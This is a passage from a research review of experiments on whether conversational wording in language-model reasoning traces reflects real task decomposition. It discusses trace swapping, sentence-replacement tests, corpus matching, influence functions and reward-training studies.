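However, these results do not complete the two-way design, because Li and colleagues did not test traces with both the words removed and the steps shuffled. The results therefore don't show whether the words help only when the steps are sound. Removing "wait" also leaves the questions and the "we" in place. Shuffling, meanwhile, damages the dialogue as well as the decomposition. The model that divided the traces into steps placed the boundaries where the writer backtracked, checked or reflected, so moving the steps separated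 objections from the statements they addressed. The "structure" that proved essential could be the order of the subgoals, the order of the conversation or both.

### Traces from the wrong problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and paired every training problem with a complete trace from a different one. They trained small models from scratch to find a route through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. The correct traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and listed each square the algorithm considered or finished with, its distance from the start and its estimated distance from the goal. A program could therefore check every step, which is impossible for a trace in ordinary English.

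A model trained without traces solved 10.0 per cent of new mazes of the same type. One trained on correct traces solved 79.9 per cent, and one trained on swapped traces solved 83.3 per cent, even though it never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given. In a second experiment, where the mazes were more open, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent for the model trained on correct traces.

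Reward training made answers more accurate without making the traces more valid. The model trained on swapped traces improved from 83.3 to 99.5 per cent accuracy on the first type of maze but still produced no valid traces. In the open-maze experiment, the model trained on correct traces improved from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. A single illegal step makes a whole trace invalid, but occasional errors cannot explain why the model trained on swapped traces produced no valid ones.

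These results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, where steps from other problems made the model worse. But a swapped maze trace is still a coherent search of some maze, whereas the inserted mathematics steps came from many traces and did not fit together. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that consistency is what matters. As they swapped a larger share of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered. They report broadly similar results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, so the first model's size and lack of pretraining seem unlikely to explain the findings.

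In the maze experiments, having a coherent trace raised accuracy by about 70 points, whether or not it was the correct trace. A fall in accuracy after removing a trace is therefore weak evidence that the model was using its content. The maze traces contain no dialogue, so they aren't direct evidence about whether voices help, but for the same reason an experiment that deletes dialogue should replace it with text of similar length.

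### Replacing one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, intervened in traces as a model wrote them. They stopped the model before a given sentence, let it write a different one and continue to an answer, and repeated this 100 times. They then compared the answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence. The importance of a sentence S is the difference between the two distributions of answers, counting only replacements T that differ from S in meaning:

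**importance(S) = KL[ P(answer | T) ‖ P(answer | S) ]**

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. As an invented example, suppose a model solves the Countdown puzzle in 70 of 100 continuations after "Can we get there by multiplying?" and in 40 of 100 after something else. If we count only right and wrong answers, the question's importance is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.19.

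The test used 20 traces from a distilled 14-billion-parameter model on ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked mattered more than sentences that contained calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, gives the opposite ranking, with calculations seeming to matter most. The two results are compatible if a plan largely determines which calculations follow. A model that is free to continue would then do those calculations anyway, so the sentences containing them would add little.

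This is good evidence that some sentences in a trace direct the reasoning that follows, as setting a subgoal should, but not that those sentences need to be conversational. "Can we get there by multiplying?" and "Plan: multiply" set the same subgoal. Bogdan and colleagues leave out replacements with the same meaning because they are little help in testing whether the content matters, but a test of dialogue should keep them. If the plain version led to the right answer as often as the question did, the effect would come from the subgoal rather than the conversational wording.

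### Looking for subgoals inside the network

A decomposition does not have to appear in the text. Bogdan and colleagues use the example of finding how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's reasoning first leads towards 5 × 4 = 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits, so the answer is 3 + 16 = 19. An internal test would have to find the two subgoals of the correct split, which are the binary length of the leading digit and the binary length of the rest.

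The experimenter would first train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to detect the 3 before the model writes it. If the probe succeeds, the number is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, the experimenter would replace those activations with the corresponding ones from a problem whose leading digit is 1, which needs one binary place. A model that adds the two lengths should now answer 17. It should answer 18 with activations from a leading 2, and 20 with activations from a leading 9.

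If the answer stays at 19, the model did not obtain it through that representation of the subgoal, though it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Scattered wrong answers would suggest that the replacement only damaged the computation. Answers of 17, 18 and 20 would be strong evidence of decomposition, since a model reciting a remembered answer would not be expected to produce those numbers. The same procedure would work whether the trace read like an argument between colleagues or contained no words.

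Bogdan and colleagues looked inside the model to see which sentences it draws on later, but did not replace intermediate results in this way. An attention head is a component that lets a token take in information from earlier tokens. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, attend mostly to a few earlier sentences. These sentences tend to be plans, expressions of doubt and checks, while calculations receive little attention. Disabling receiver heads reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads.

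Attention alone does not prove influence, so they also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. In 19 of the 20 traces, these effects correlated positively with the effects of replacing sentences, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention captures direct effects, while replacing a sentence also captures indirect ones. The correlations are still too low for either method to substitute for the other.

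*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the attention measure to a smaller distilled model and also finds that many influential sentences plan or reflect without adding any calculation or fact. The study aims to alter traces so that other developers cannot easily train a model on them, and these sentences are good ones to alter because changing them leaves the content and the final answer largely intact. The finding supports the idea that traces have an organising layer. But a sentence can receive a lot of attention without containing a subgoal, and neither study shows the model using an intermediate result in a later step.

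### When the text and the computation differ

A model can decompose a task even when its trace looks useless, because the text is only a small part of what passes from one token to the next. While a model writes "Hmm, let me see", its activations may hold the length of the leading digit, and later tokens can use that result through attention even if the text never mentions it. The maze models trained on swapped traces are an extreme case, since they must find the route by some computation other than the search they write down. It is unknown whether that computation splits the route into parts. The model trained on the first type of maze solved only 0.2 per cent of the open ones, so what it learned did not carry over well.

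Conversely, a model that already has the answer can write a sensible trace without decomposing the task. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) varied whether the final answer was visible in the prompt and found that performance depended far more on the answer than on the reasoning steps. Models wrote coherent reasoning towards an answer they were given, but often failed to reach the answer when given only the reasoning. The study mainly used one set of text problems, so its results may not hold for other kinds of task.

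A model can also copy a subgoal from an example. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a case in which the prompt included a worked problem that split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups, each with a sum of about 18. The model was then given a different problem, which required a number divisible by 22 made from the same digits. It wrote that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18. The paper treats this as a misapplied step, but the claim is true if the number uses each digit once. The two sums must add up to 36 and differ by a multiple of 11, which is possible only if both are 18. The model had copied a correct subgoal without deriving it, so a reader who checked only whether the step was correct would have wrongly concluded that the model had decomposed the problem.

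For similar reasons, *Position* (2025) objects to treating readable traces as the cause of the answer, or their length as a measure of effort. The maze experiments support the objection about length. The rank correlation between trace length and maze difficulty was 0.98 on the type of maze used in training, but 0.02 on the open mazes.

The memorised Countdown solution shows why the replacement test is useful. A model that remembers (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 can still write "so we need 8 from the other three", which would look exactly like a working subgoal. If an experimenter replaced the model's internal representation of 8 with one of 7, the answer would move towards 28 if the model was multiplying, but would stay at 32 if it was reciting.

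## Searching the training text for what the model says

Whether a model is reciting depends partly on its training text, which researchers can search only if the developers have published it. The developers of R1 and QwQ, the reasoning models in Kim and colleagues' counts, released the weights but not the training data. Outsiders can therefore compare those models' reasoning traces only with public web text, and a phrase missing from that text may still have been in the training data.

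A few developers publish their full training data along with their models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a reasoning model released with its training text and intermediate versions from every stage, so that researchers can trace its reasoning back to the data. But the developers deliberately included thinking traces in a later stage of the base model's training, and the fine-tuning data contain long synthetic ones. A conversational phrase in an Olmo trace may therefore come from another model's trace rather than from human conversation.

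### Exact matching

A corpus of several trillion tokens is too large to read for every query. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of "let's check that" are then next to one another in the list, so the program finds the first and last and calculates the count from their positions in the list. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

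*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of index to compare a model's whole response with its training data. For each position in the response, the program finds the longest run of tokens that starts there and occurs word for word in the corpus, then drops any run that lies inside a longer one. For one model in the Olmo family, the program searches 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about four and a half seconds to process a typical response.

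The program multiplies together the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match and displays only the matches with the smallest products, about one for every twenty tokens of the response. This favours long matches with rare words. "Let's check that" is short and consists of common words, so the program would usually leave it out. A study of dialogue would do better to query the index directly.

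Matches also need a baseline, because people often repeat phrases that others have written. Liu, Min and colleagues took human-written documents that were not in their 360-billion-token index and measured how much of the text before each token also appeared word for word in the index. The median was six tokens, so a six-token match in a reasoning trace is not evidence of copying.

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) compared models with people on the same writing tasks in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. The models' developers had not disclosed their training data, so the researchers searched 10 terabytes of web text instead, counting only matches of at least 50 characters. These matches made up about 7 to 15 per cent of the output, depending on the model. The median for human stories, explanations and film reviews was zero, although plagiarised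 reviews raised the average for human reviews above 7 per cent. When the models wrote news articles, their text matched the web almost twice as much for events before their training data ended as for later events. This suggests that they were drawing on memory and not only on the stock phrases of journalism.

A 50-character threshold would exclude most of the phrases that make a trace conversational. For example, "let's check that" has 16 characters. A fair baseline would be recordings of people talking through the same puzzles, made after the developers collected the corpus. If these people used such a phrase about as often as the model does, finding it in the corpus would show only that it is ordinary English.

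### A familiar phrase beside an unfamiliar sum

Suppose a model writes "Let's check that: (46 − 29) × 13 + 58 = 279", and a search of its training text finds "Let's check that" in 40,000 documents and the calculation in none. These counts are invented, but one would expect this pattern.

The search may support the conclusion that the model worked out the sum, but it doesn't show that the model copied the words. A phrase this common would be in the corpus whether the model used it as a strategy or out of habit, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The 40,000 documents do show that the model had plenty of opportunity to learn the phrase before reward training. They would be more informative if the researcher read what follows the phrase in each one. If a check usually follows, the model could have learned from the corpus when to use the phrase as well as how to write it.

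The sum's absence from the corpus makes it unlikely that the model memorised this line word for word, but it is weak evidence against a template, which would also produce new lines. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so they can fill the layout "(a − b) × c + d" in 90⁴, or about 66 million, ways, most of which probably occur nowhere in the corpus. The sum's correctness matters more, because a template filled with arbitrary numbers would rarely give a true equation. The model must have calculated 279 or combined smaller remembered facts, such as 17 × 13 = 221. Combining remembered facts is compatible with task decomposition, since people do the same with multiplication tables.

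Exact matching also misses the same sum written in another notation, such as "58 + 13*(46-29)". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem in computer code, where each renamed variable in a copied program breaks the match. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method. Different numbers would break up a copied puzzle dialogue in the same way, so the search would return fragments such as "what about" and "we left one out", which occur in many unrelated documents.

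Arithmetic is not always new either. In one example from Liu, Blanton and colleagues, an Olmo model solves a competition problem that requires the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. The line that calculates this number, 210, appears word for word in the data from the later stages of the model's training. The researchers caution that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

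### Attributing single tokens

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, used corpus counts to ask why a model chose one token over its alternatives. Their method, STIM, takes the 20 tokens that the model considered most likely at a given point and compares their probabilities with their frequencies in the corpus:

**local score = ρ[ P(xᵢ | context), count(w, xᵢ) ]  for i = 1, …, 20**

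The xᵢ are the 20 candidates. P is the probability the model gave each one, and w is the longest stretch of text just before the chosen token that also precedes that token somewhere in the corpus. The rank correlation ρ is 1 if the model ranks the candidates exactly as the corpus does, and near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

Two other scores replace w with words from further away. The long-range score counts how often each candidate occurs with the five most influential tokens in the question. The mid-range score does the same with five tokens from the model's earlier output. In one example, a model miscounts the fruit in a list and writes "appearing 5 times". The wrong 5 has a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03, which suggests that the model followed a common phrase instead of the list.

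Li, Chen and colleagues applied STIM to an Olmo model with 13 billion parameters on four tasks, each in a familiar and a rarer version. The rarer arithmetic problems used larger numbers, decimals or binary, and the rarer lists were longer or named less common fruit. In the rarer capitalisation task, the model had to capitalise only the last word of a book title. For each wrong answer, one model located the first faulty step and another picked out the wrong tokens in that step.

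| Task | Accuracy, familiar version (per cent) | Accuracy, rarer version (per cent) | Wrong tokens with local score highest, familiar (per cent) | Wrong tokens with local score highest, rarer (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 82.0 | 25.6 | 67.3 | 47.4 |
| Formulas | 89.8 | 39.3 | 51.7 | 44.3 |
| Counting | 43.1 | 19.2 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Capitalisation | 26.7 | 53.1 | 64.7 | 64.9 |

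The 67 per cent figure, which the abstract cites to present local memorisation as the main cause of errors, does not mean that memorisation caused two thirds of them. One of the three scores has to be the highest for every token, even if all three are low, so a share of about a third would be unremarkable. The comparison within faulty steps is better evidence. The token with the highest score of any kind was one of the wrong tokens 31.2 per cent of the time, compared with 14.2 per cent for a token picked at random. For word problems, the figures were 45.5 and 15.8 per cent.

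However, correct steps had higher scores than wrong ones in the familiar versions, and wrong steps scored higher only in the rarer versions. This makes it hard to treat the score as a measure of recall, because recall and calculation can produce the same answer. For example, 56 is presumably the number that most often follows "7 × 8 =" in the corpus, and a model that multiplies will also put 56 first.

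It is also unclear whether the counts come from the right corpus. Li, Chen and colleagues used Dolma 1.7, whereas Liu, Blanton and colleagues list a different collection, olmo-mix-1124, for the 32-billion-parameter model of the same generation. If the smaller model was also trained on olmo-mix-1124, the frequencies are only approximately right.

The study provides little evidence about dialogue because it excluded sentences such as "Let's verify" from its analysis as having no substance. Scoring them would not help much anyway, since "check" commonly follows "let's" under either explanation. Scoring subgoals would be more useful. In "so we need 8 from the other three", a model that derived the 8 from the puzzle should rank its candidates by what the puzzle requires, regardless of which numbers usually follow "so we need". An experimenter could compare scores across many puzzles with different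 subgoals. Consistently high scores together with wrong subgoals would suggest recall.

### Estimating the influence of a document

Matching and STIM both depend on shared words. An influence function estimates how the trained model would have changed if one training document had counted for slightly more. The exact way to find out is to retrain the model, which would be far too expensive to do for each document. The estimate is

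**I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)**

Here x is the document and θ stands for all the model's parameters. L(x, θ) is the model's loss on the document, which is large when the model predicts the document badly. The function f is the quantity the researcher wants to explain, usually the log-probability of a particular response. Each ∇ is a gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes, and ᵀ turns the first list from a column into a row so that the lists can be multiplied. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the total training loss and describes how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters.

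Suppose a model has a single parameter. If ∇f is 2, ∇L is −3 and H is 10, the influence is −2 × (1/10) × (−3) = 0.6, so more weight on the document makes the response more likely. If H is 100, because other documents constrain the parameter more tightly, the influence is only 0.06. For a model with billions of parameters, H is too large to calculate, so researchers use an approximation that treats the layers as independent. It also covers only the feed-forward parts of the network. Leaving out attention could matter for dialogue, where a reply depends on an earlier turn.

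### Answers and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to test whether models retrieve the steps of a calculation from memory. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each response from two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations.

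Ruis and colleagues distinguish documents that contain the answer from documents that show a procedure. For the factual questions that the models answered correctly, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. For reasoning questions, this happened twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, lower-ranked documents contained the result of at least one step, so the answers were not simply missing from the sample.

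Documents that showed a procedure ranked high instead. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger, the 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, whereas factual questions mostly depended on separate documents.

In Countdown, a document with the answer would contain the line (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. A document with the procedure might show someone dividing a different target by one of the given numbers and then trying to make the quotient from the remaining numbers. If the second kind proved more influential, that would be evidence against recall of the solution, but the model could still have learned either a general way of splitting problems or a template for this kind of puzzle. Ruis and colleagues found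 no sign that the models transferred what they learned from one kind of problem to another, such as from equations to slopes.

The study has important limits. It searched only a small sample of the corpus, 5 million documents containing 2.5 billion tokens. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents outside this sample, though they consider this unlikely for such simple sums. They also ignored the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned versions of the models generated the responses. The two models' influence scores for the same question were almost uncorrelated (0.02 on average), so a source identified for one model may not be the source for another, even if both were trained on the same text.

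Influence scores reflect presentation as well as procedure, which is a further problem for the study of dialogue because dialogue is a form of presentation. In examples from a web post by Ruis and colleagues, the influence scores of two questions with the same procedure and layout had a correlation of 0.89. For one pair with the same procedure but different layouts, the correlation was 0.55, even though one step used the same numbers in both questions. A pair that shared only its layout, with no reasoning required, reached 0.38. If a forum thread influenced a conversational trace, the model might have learned from it how to solve the problem or only how to set out the text.

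### Looking for the conversations

In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning examples, including reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. They estimated each sentence's contribution by removing it from its example and calculating how far the example's influence fell. Sentences in which the writer looks for another approach after reaching a correct answer had a positive influence on both mathematics and programming. For mathematics, the most influential tokens were logical connectors in ordinary language.

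Such sentences and connectors resemble dialogue, so the finding suggests that some conversational features of the traces are useful to learn from. However, the study measures influence on the log-probability of correct solutions. If a solution includes its trace, an example full of "but" and "alternatively" can raise that probability by teaching the model to write in the same style. The original source of these features also remains unknown, because R1 wrote the examples. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists "decomposition style" among the habits that traces can pass on, along with formatting and ways of expressing uncertainty, so a fine-tuned model may learn both the conversational style and the way of splitting problems from its teacher.

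Two other recent papers study opposite ends of the range from copying to procedure, but neither examines dialogue. In *Don't Forget!*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used gradients to study how the Pythia models, an older family with public training data, memorise passages word for word. They could not reproduce 10 to 20 per cent of the passages that an earlier catalogue listed as memorised, probably because of small numerical differences between computers, so even the strictest definition of memorisation does not classify every passage consistently. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models do better on common-sense questions if they first train on abstract procedural data.

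No published study appears to have traced dialogue-like reasoning back to conversational documents in a pretraining corpus. *Ring-Zero* suggests that "brain fart" and "nailed it" come from internet forums, but this remains a hypothesis. The closest thing to evidence comes from Ruis and colleagues, who found that pages from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were more than ten times as common among the most influential documents for reasoning as in the overall sample. But these pages also contain a lot of code and mathematics. They were just as over-represented among the documents that made the responses less likely, and the mix of sources looked similar for control questions that required no reasoning.

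A more direct study could use Olmo 3 and calculate influence separately for the conversational phrases and the subgoals in each trace. Researchers would sort documents by whether they contain conversation, worked problems, both or neither. If chat without any mathematics influenced the phrases but not the subgoals, the two would probably have separate origins. If the same discussions of worked problems influenced both, the model may have learned them together. The second result would be harder to interpret, because researchers can't search for a way of splitting problems as they would for a phrase. They would have to read the documents and decide which ones split a problem in the same way as the trace, even when the two texts have no words or numbers in common.

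Finding no such document in a random sample would prove little. Olmo 3's pretraining text has about 5.9 trillion tokens, so a sample as large as the one Ruis and colleagues used would contain roughly one document in 2,400. If the model had learned a way of splitting problems from 100 documents, the sample would have about a 4 per cent chance of including any of them. Experiments that alter the corpus before training avoid this problem, because the researchers choose which documents the model learns from.

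## Varying the training text and the reward

To find out where a habit comes from, researchers can train two models that differ only in whether their training text contains the habit, then compare them. Unlike a search of a finished model's corpus, this comparison shows whether the text affects the habit.

The pretraining corpus also matters in studies of reward training. Many of these studies start from Qwen models, whose developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code used in pretraining. If such a model starts to generate objections to its own reasoning during reward training, outsiders cannot tell whether the reward created this pattern or strengthened one already learned from the synthetic text.

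### Reward training on known mixtures

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on published text before applying reward training. Almost every mixture contained two collections of mathematical documents, FineMath-3+ and Algebraic-Stack. The researchers added different amounts of three sets of worked problems, each with a recognisable style.

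| Set | Problems | Model that wrote the solutions | Style | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | GPT-3.5 | Python code | The code is always a function with the same name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Mixtral-8x7B | Python code with a short introduction and conclusion | Special tags surround the code |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | Prose and equations | Neither kind of code is present |

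For reward training, the models answered school word problems from the GSM8K set and received 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward did not favour code over prose, but a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM style within its first pass through the questions. Accuracy rose fastest during the same period. By the end of training, the model was right more often on a single attempt, but its attempts were less varied, and the chance that at least one of 64 was right had fallen slightly.

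A simple calculation shows how a reward for accuracy can favour a style. Suppose that a model writes in style A with probability q_A and in style B with probability q_B, and that these attempts are right with probabilities a and b. In each round, the trainer keeps only the right attempts and adjusts the model until it uses the two styles in the same proportions as those attempts. This multiplies the odds of style A by a/b, so after n rounds they are

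**odds of A against B = (q_A / q_B) · (a / b)ⁿ**

In one mixture, Zhao and colleagues included OpenMathInstruct1 four times. Before reward training, the small model wrote 62 per cent of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28 per cent in the TinyGSM style. If TinyGSM-style answers were right 1.5 times as often (an invented figure), the ratio of TinyGSM-style to OpenMathInstruct1-style answers would rise from 0.45 to just over 1 after two rounds of reward training and to 26 after ten. The real model did switch to the TinyGSM style within the first pass.

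The formula fails for the next mixture, which included OpenMathInstruct1 eight times. The model started with similar shares of the two styles, and its TinyGSM-style answers were again more accurate, but it settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 style. Its final accuracy was lower than the other model's and fell further near the end of training. This may be because a and b change during training, since a model can improve faster in one style than in the other. In most runs, the style that took over was the one that had been most accurate at the start, and Zhao and colleagues treat the exception as a failure of reward training. Even so, a style can take over without being the best one available to the model.

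Reward training can also spread features that do nothing for accuracy. In another run, the researchers pretrained a small model on TinyGSM alone, so it had no other style to switch to. Reward training still improved its accuracy, and it made the model's answers resemble TinyGSM more closely. The model more often copied the question into the description at the top of the function and left out comments, and it settled on one kind of quotation mark. Copying the question could conceivably help, but the choice of quotation mark doesn't affect what the code calculates.

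A conversational phrase could spread in the same way. The sample solution that Zhao and colleagues print from OpenMathInstruct1 opens with "Let's solve this problem using Python code", although it has only one speaker. They did not count the word "let's", but if that opening is common in the set, the model that settled on that set's style would have written it much more often after reward training, even though the other style was more accurate at the start.

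How completely one style takes over also depends on the training method. The results above come from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for reward training, which includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. When the researchers made the penalty ten times as strong, some prose answers survived and single-attempt accuracy was about the same. They also tried expert iteration, in which the model writes 64 solutions to each problem, the trainer fine-tunes the original base model on the correct ones, and the cycle repeats. This caused only a mild shift towards one style, but accuracy also improved less. One model scored below 45 per cent after three cycles, compared with 60 per cent under PPO.

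### The effects of scale and of the corpus

The larger models also settled on one style, but often not the one the small model used. With all three datasets in the mixture, the billion-parameter model switched to prose, although prose was its least common style at the start and its TinyGSM-style answers were more accurate. With TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, it settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 style, which the small model had stopped using. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at reaching correct answers in natural language, while a smaller one depends on simple, predictable code.

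Dialogue might outperform the alternatives at one model size and do worse at another, even with the same corpus and reward, which complicates any inference from small models to large ones. Most controlled experiments use models with at most a few billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1 has.

To see whether reward training did more than select a style, the researchers tested the billion-parameter models on MATH-500, a set of harder problems that they had not used in reward training. The table gives single-attempt accuracy. MMQA is another question-and-answer set.

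| Problem sets in the pretraining mixture | Before reward training (per cent) | After reward training (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4 | 43.8 |
| OpenMathInstruct2 and MMQA | 34.6 | 44.4 |

The training corpus affected accuracy more than reward training, which added between 4 and 10 points. Adding OpenMathInstruct2 to TinyGSM raised accuracy by almost 29 points before any reward training, and the models whose corpus included OpenMathInstruct2 then gained the most from reward training. Part of the advantage comes from familiarity, because many OpenMathInstruct2 problems are modelled on training problems from the same collection as MATH-500.

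Reward training improved more than layout. The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to classify the mistakes that disappeared after reward training, and for most models the largest groups were misread questions and faulty algebra or logic. However, the models' single-attempt accuracy hardly changed on competition problems from 2022 to 2024.

*Echo Chamber* is good evidence about how reward training treats the styles in a corpus, but it doesn't cover dialogue. The three sets differ in their use of code and prose, and a Python function can split a problem into parts as well as a paragraph can. TinyGSM solutions name their intermediate results, such as the total cost of some oranges, and combine them in the last line. When a model switched from one set's style to another's, it may have kept the same decomposition and changed only how it was written.

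### Supplying reasoning behaviour before the reward

Gandhi and colleagues studied two behaviours closer to decomposition: checking results and backing out of failing approaches. They gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same reward training on Countdown, and Qwen improved far more. Even before this training, Qwen's base model tended to show both behaviours, while Llama's seldom did.

As described earlier, fine-tuning Llama on examples of these behaviours made the subsequent reward training much more effective. Examples that showed the behaviours but reached a wrong answer prepared the model about as well as correct ones did, so the benefit came mainly from the behaviours rather than the correctness of the answers.

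The researchers then continued Llama's pretraining on web mathematics filtered for their four problem-solving behaviours. During reward training, the model then improved in much the same way as Qwen. Because the researchers chose the added text, this is stronger evidence about where the behaviour came from than finding a matching phrase in a corpus. A model can acquire useful reasoning behaviour from text, and reward training can then build on it.

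The experiment doesn't separate the effect of backtracking from the effect of dialogue. People who give up on an approach often write "no, that won't work, let's try something else", so text chosen for backtracking probably contains more conversational wording than other text. Llama had also been pretrained on an enormous corpus before the researchers added anything, and that corpus must have contained a great deal of conversation.

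### Rewarding accuracy alone

Kim and colleagues looked for dialogue directly, but they started from a finished base model, Qwen-2.5-3B. They rewarded its attempts at Countdown according to

**R = 0.9 · accuracy + 0.1 · format**

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Format is 1 if the attempt contains a marked block of reasoning and a marked answer. With the right format, a correct attempt therefore scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0.1, however many questions or objections either contains. Training used PPO and lasted 250 steps. Every ten steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,024 puzzles kept out of training.

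Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and so did the amount of dialogue. Questions with answers increased first, followed by changes of perspective and conflicts between perspectives. Changes of perspective peaked at about step 160 and then became less common. Kim and colleagues attribute this decline to the model reaching answers with fewer of them. Reconciliation hardly increased. A trace from step 40 works through combinations mechanically, whereas one from step 120 uses "we" and contains the remark "Again no luck" and a suggestion to try negative numbers. The LLM judge described two characters in the later trace, a methodical solver and a more exploratory one.

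The traces clearly show the change in wording, which was not rewarded. It is less clear how much of the rise in the counts is dialogue, because the judge's labels overlap. A model that learns to test more sums will appear to use more dialogue, even if it only lists the sums. Verification rose more than any other problem-solving behaviour and closely tracked the rise in questions and answers, as expected if many of the same sentences received both labels.

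Subgoal counts are more relevant to task decomposition, and they changed differently from the question counts. Subgoal setting and backward chaining increased modestly and then gradually declined. If the model had been learning to split puzzles through dialogue, we would expect subgoals to become more common along with the questions. Many more checks, more changes of approach and few stated subgoals fit a model that is getting better at trial and error. This evidence is not conclusive, because the judge's subgoal counts are less reliable than most of its other counts, and a practised model might split a puzzle without writing the parts down.

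The rise in dialogue does suggest that conversational attempts were right more often than others, at least at some stage. The advantage could have been small. In the formula above, if attempts containing a question were right only 5 per cent more often than those without, the odds of writing a question would grow more than elevenfold over 50 rounds. But the advantage may not come from the question itself. If the people in Qwen's corpus who ask themselves questions are also more careful with their sums, reward training will favour both habits.

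Reward training does not always increase this kind of wording either. In the study by Kou and colleagues, nearly all the models that did not use "wait" before reward training still rarely used it afterwards. If rewarding accuracy reliably taught models to interrupt themselves, more of them should have started using the word, unless they questioned themselves in other words.

### Dialogue against monologue

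In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct to solve problems as a dialogue between two, three or four thinkers with different personalities and expertise. They told it not to make the thinkers too polite and that disagreement can help. They also collected monologues in which a single voice solves the same problems. They fine-tuned one copy of the small base model on 500 dialogues and another on 500 monologues, then gave both the reward training described above. They repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-3B.

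| Model | Reward-training step | Accuracy after dialogue (per cent) | Accuracy after monologue (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | about 38 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40 | about 18 |

This experiment can show whether examples written as conversations make reward training more effective. It doesn't explain how such dialogue originates, because the fine-tuned models learned theirs from text that another model wrote on request.

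They appear to make it faster. If both Qwen models were tested on 1,024 puzzles, the standard error of the difference at step 40 is about 2 points, so the choice of puzzles cannot explain a gap of 10. Some of the gap might come from variation between training runs, since the same procedure can improve sooner in one run than in another, and the published comparison does not report that variation. Llama shows a gap in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

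It is less certain that dialogue raises final accuracy. The Qwen models fine-tuned on dialogue and monologue eventually converged, and the model with no fine-tuning caught up too, so for Qwen the dialogues saved training time but did not raise final accuracy. Kim and colleagues nevertheless write that dialogue gives higher final accuracy. This claim must rest on Llama, where they describe the monologue model as levelling off at around 18 per cent. Yet in the caption to the curves for both model families, they write that dialogue and monologue eventually converge. Gandhi and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B reached roughly 30 to 35 per cent with reward training alone. The puzzles and settings may have differed, but 18 per cent is unlikely to be the most that this model can achieve without dialogue.

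### Whether the examples were matched

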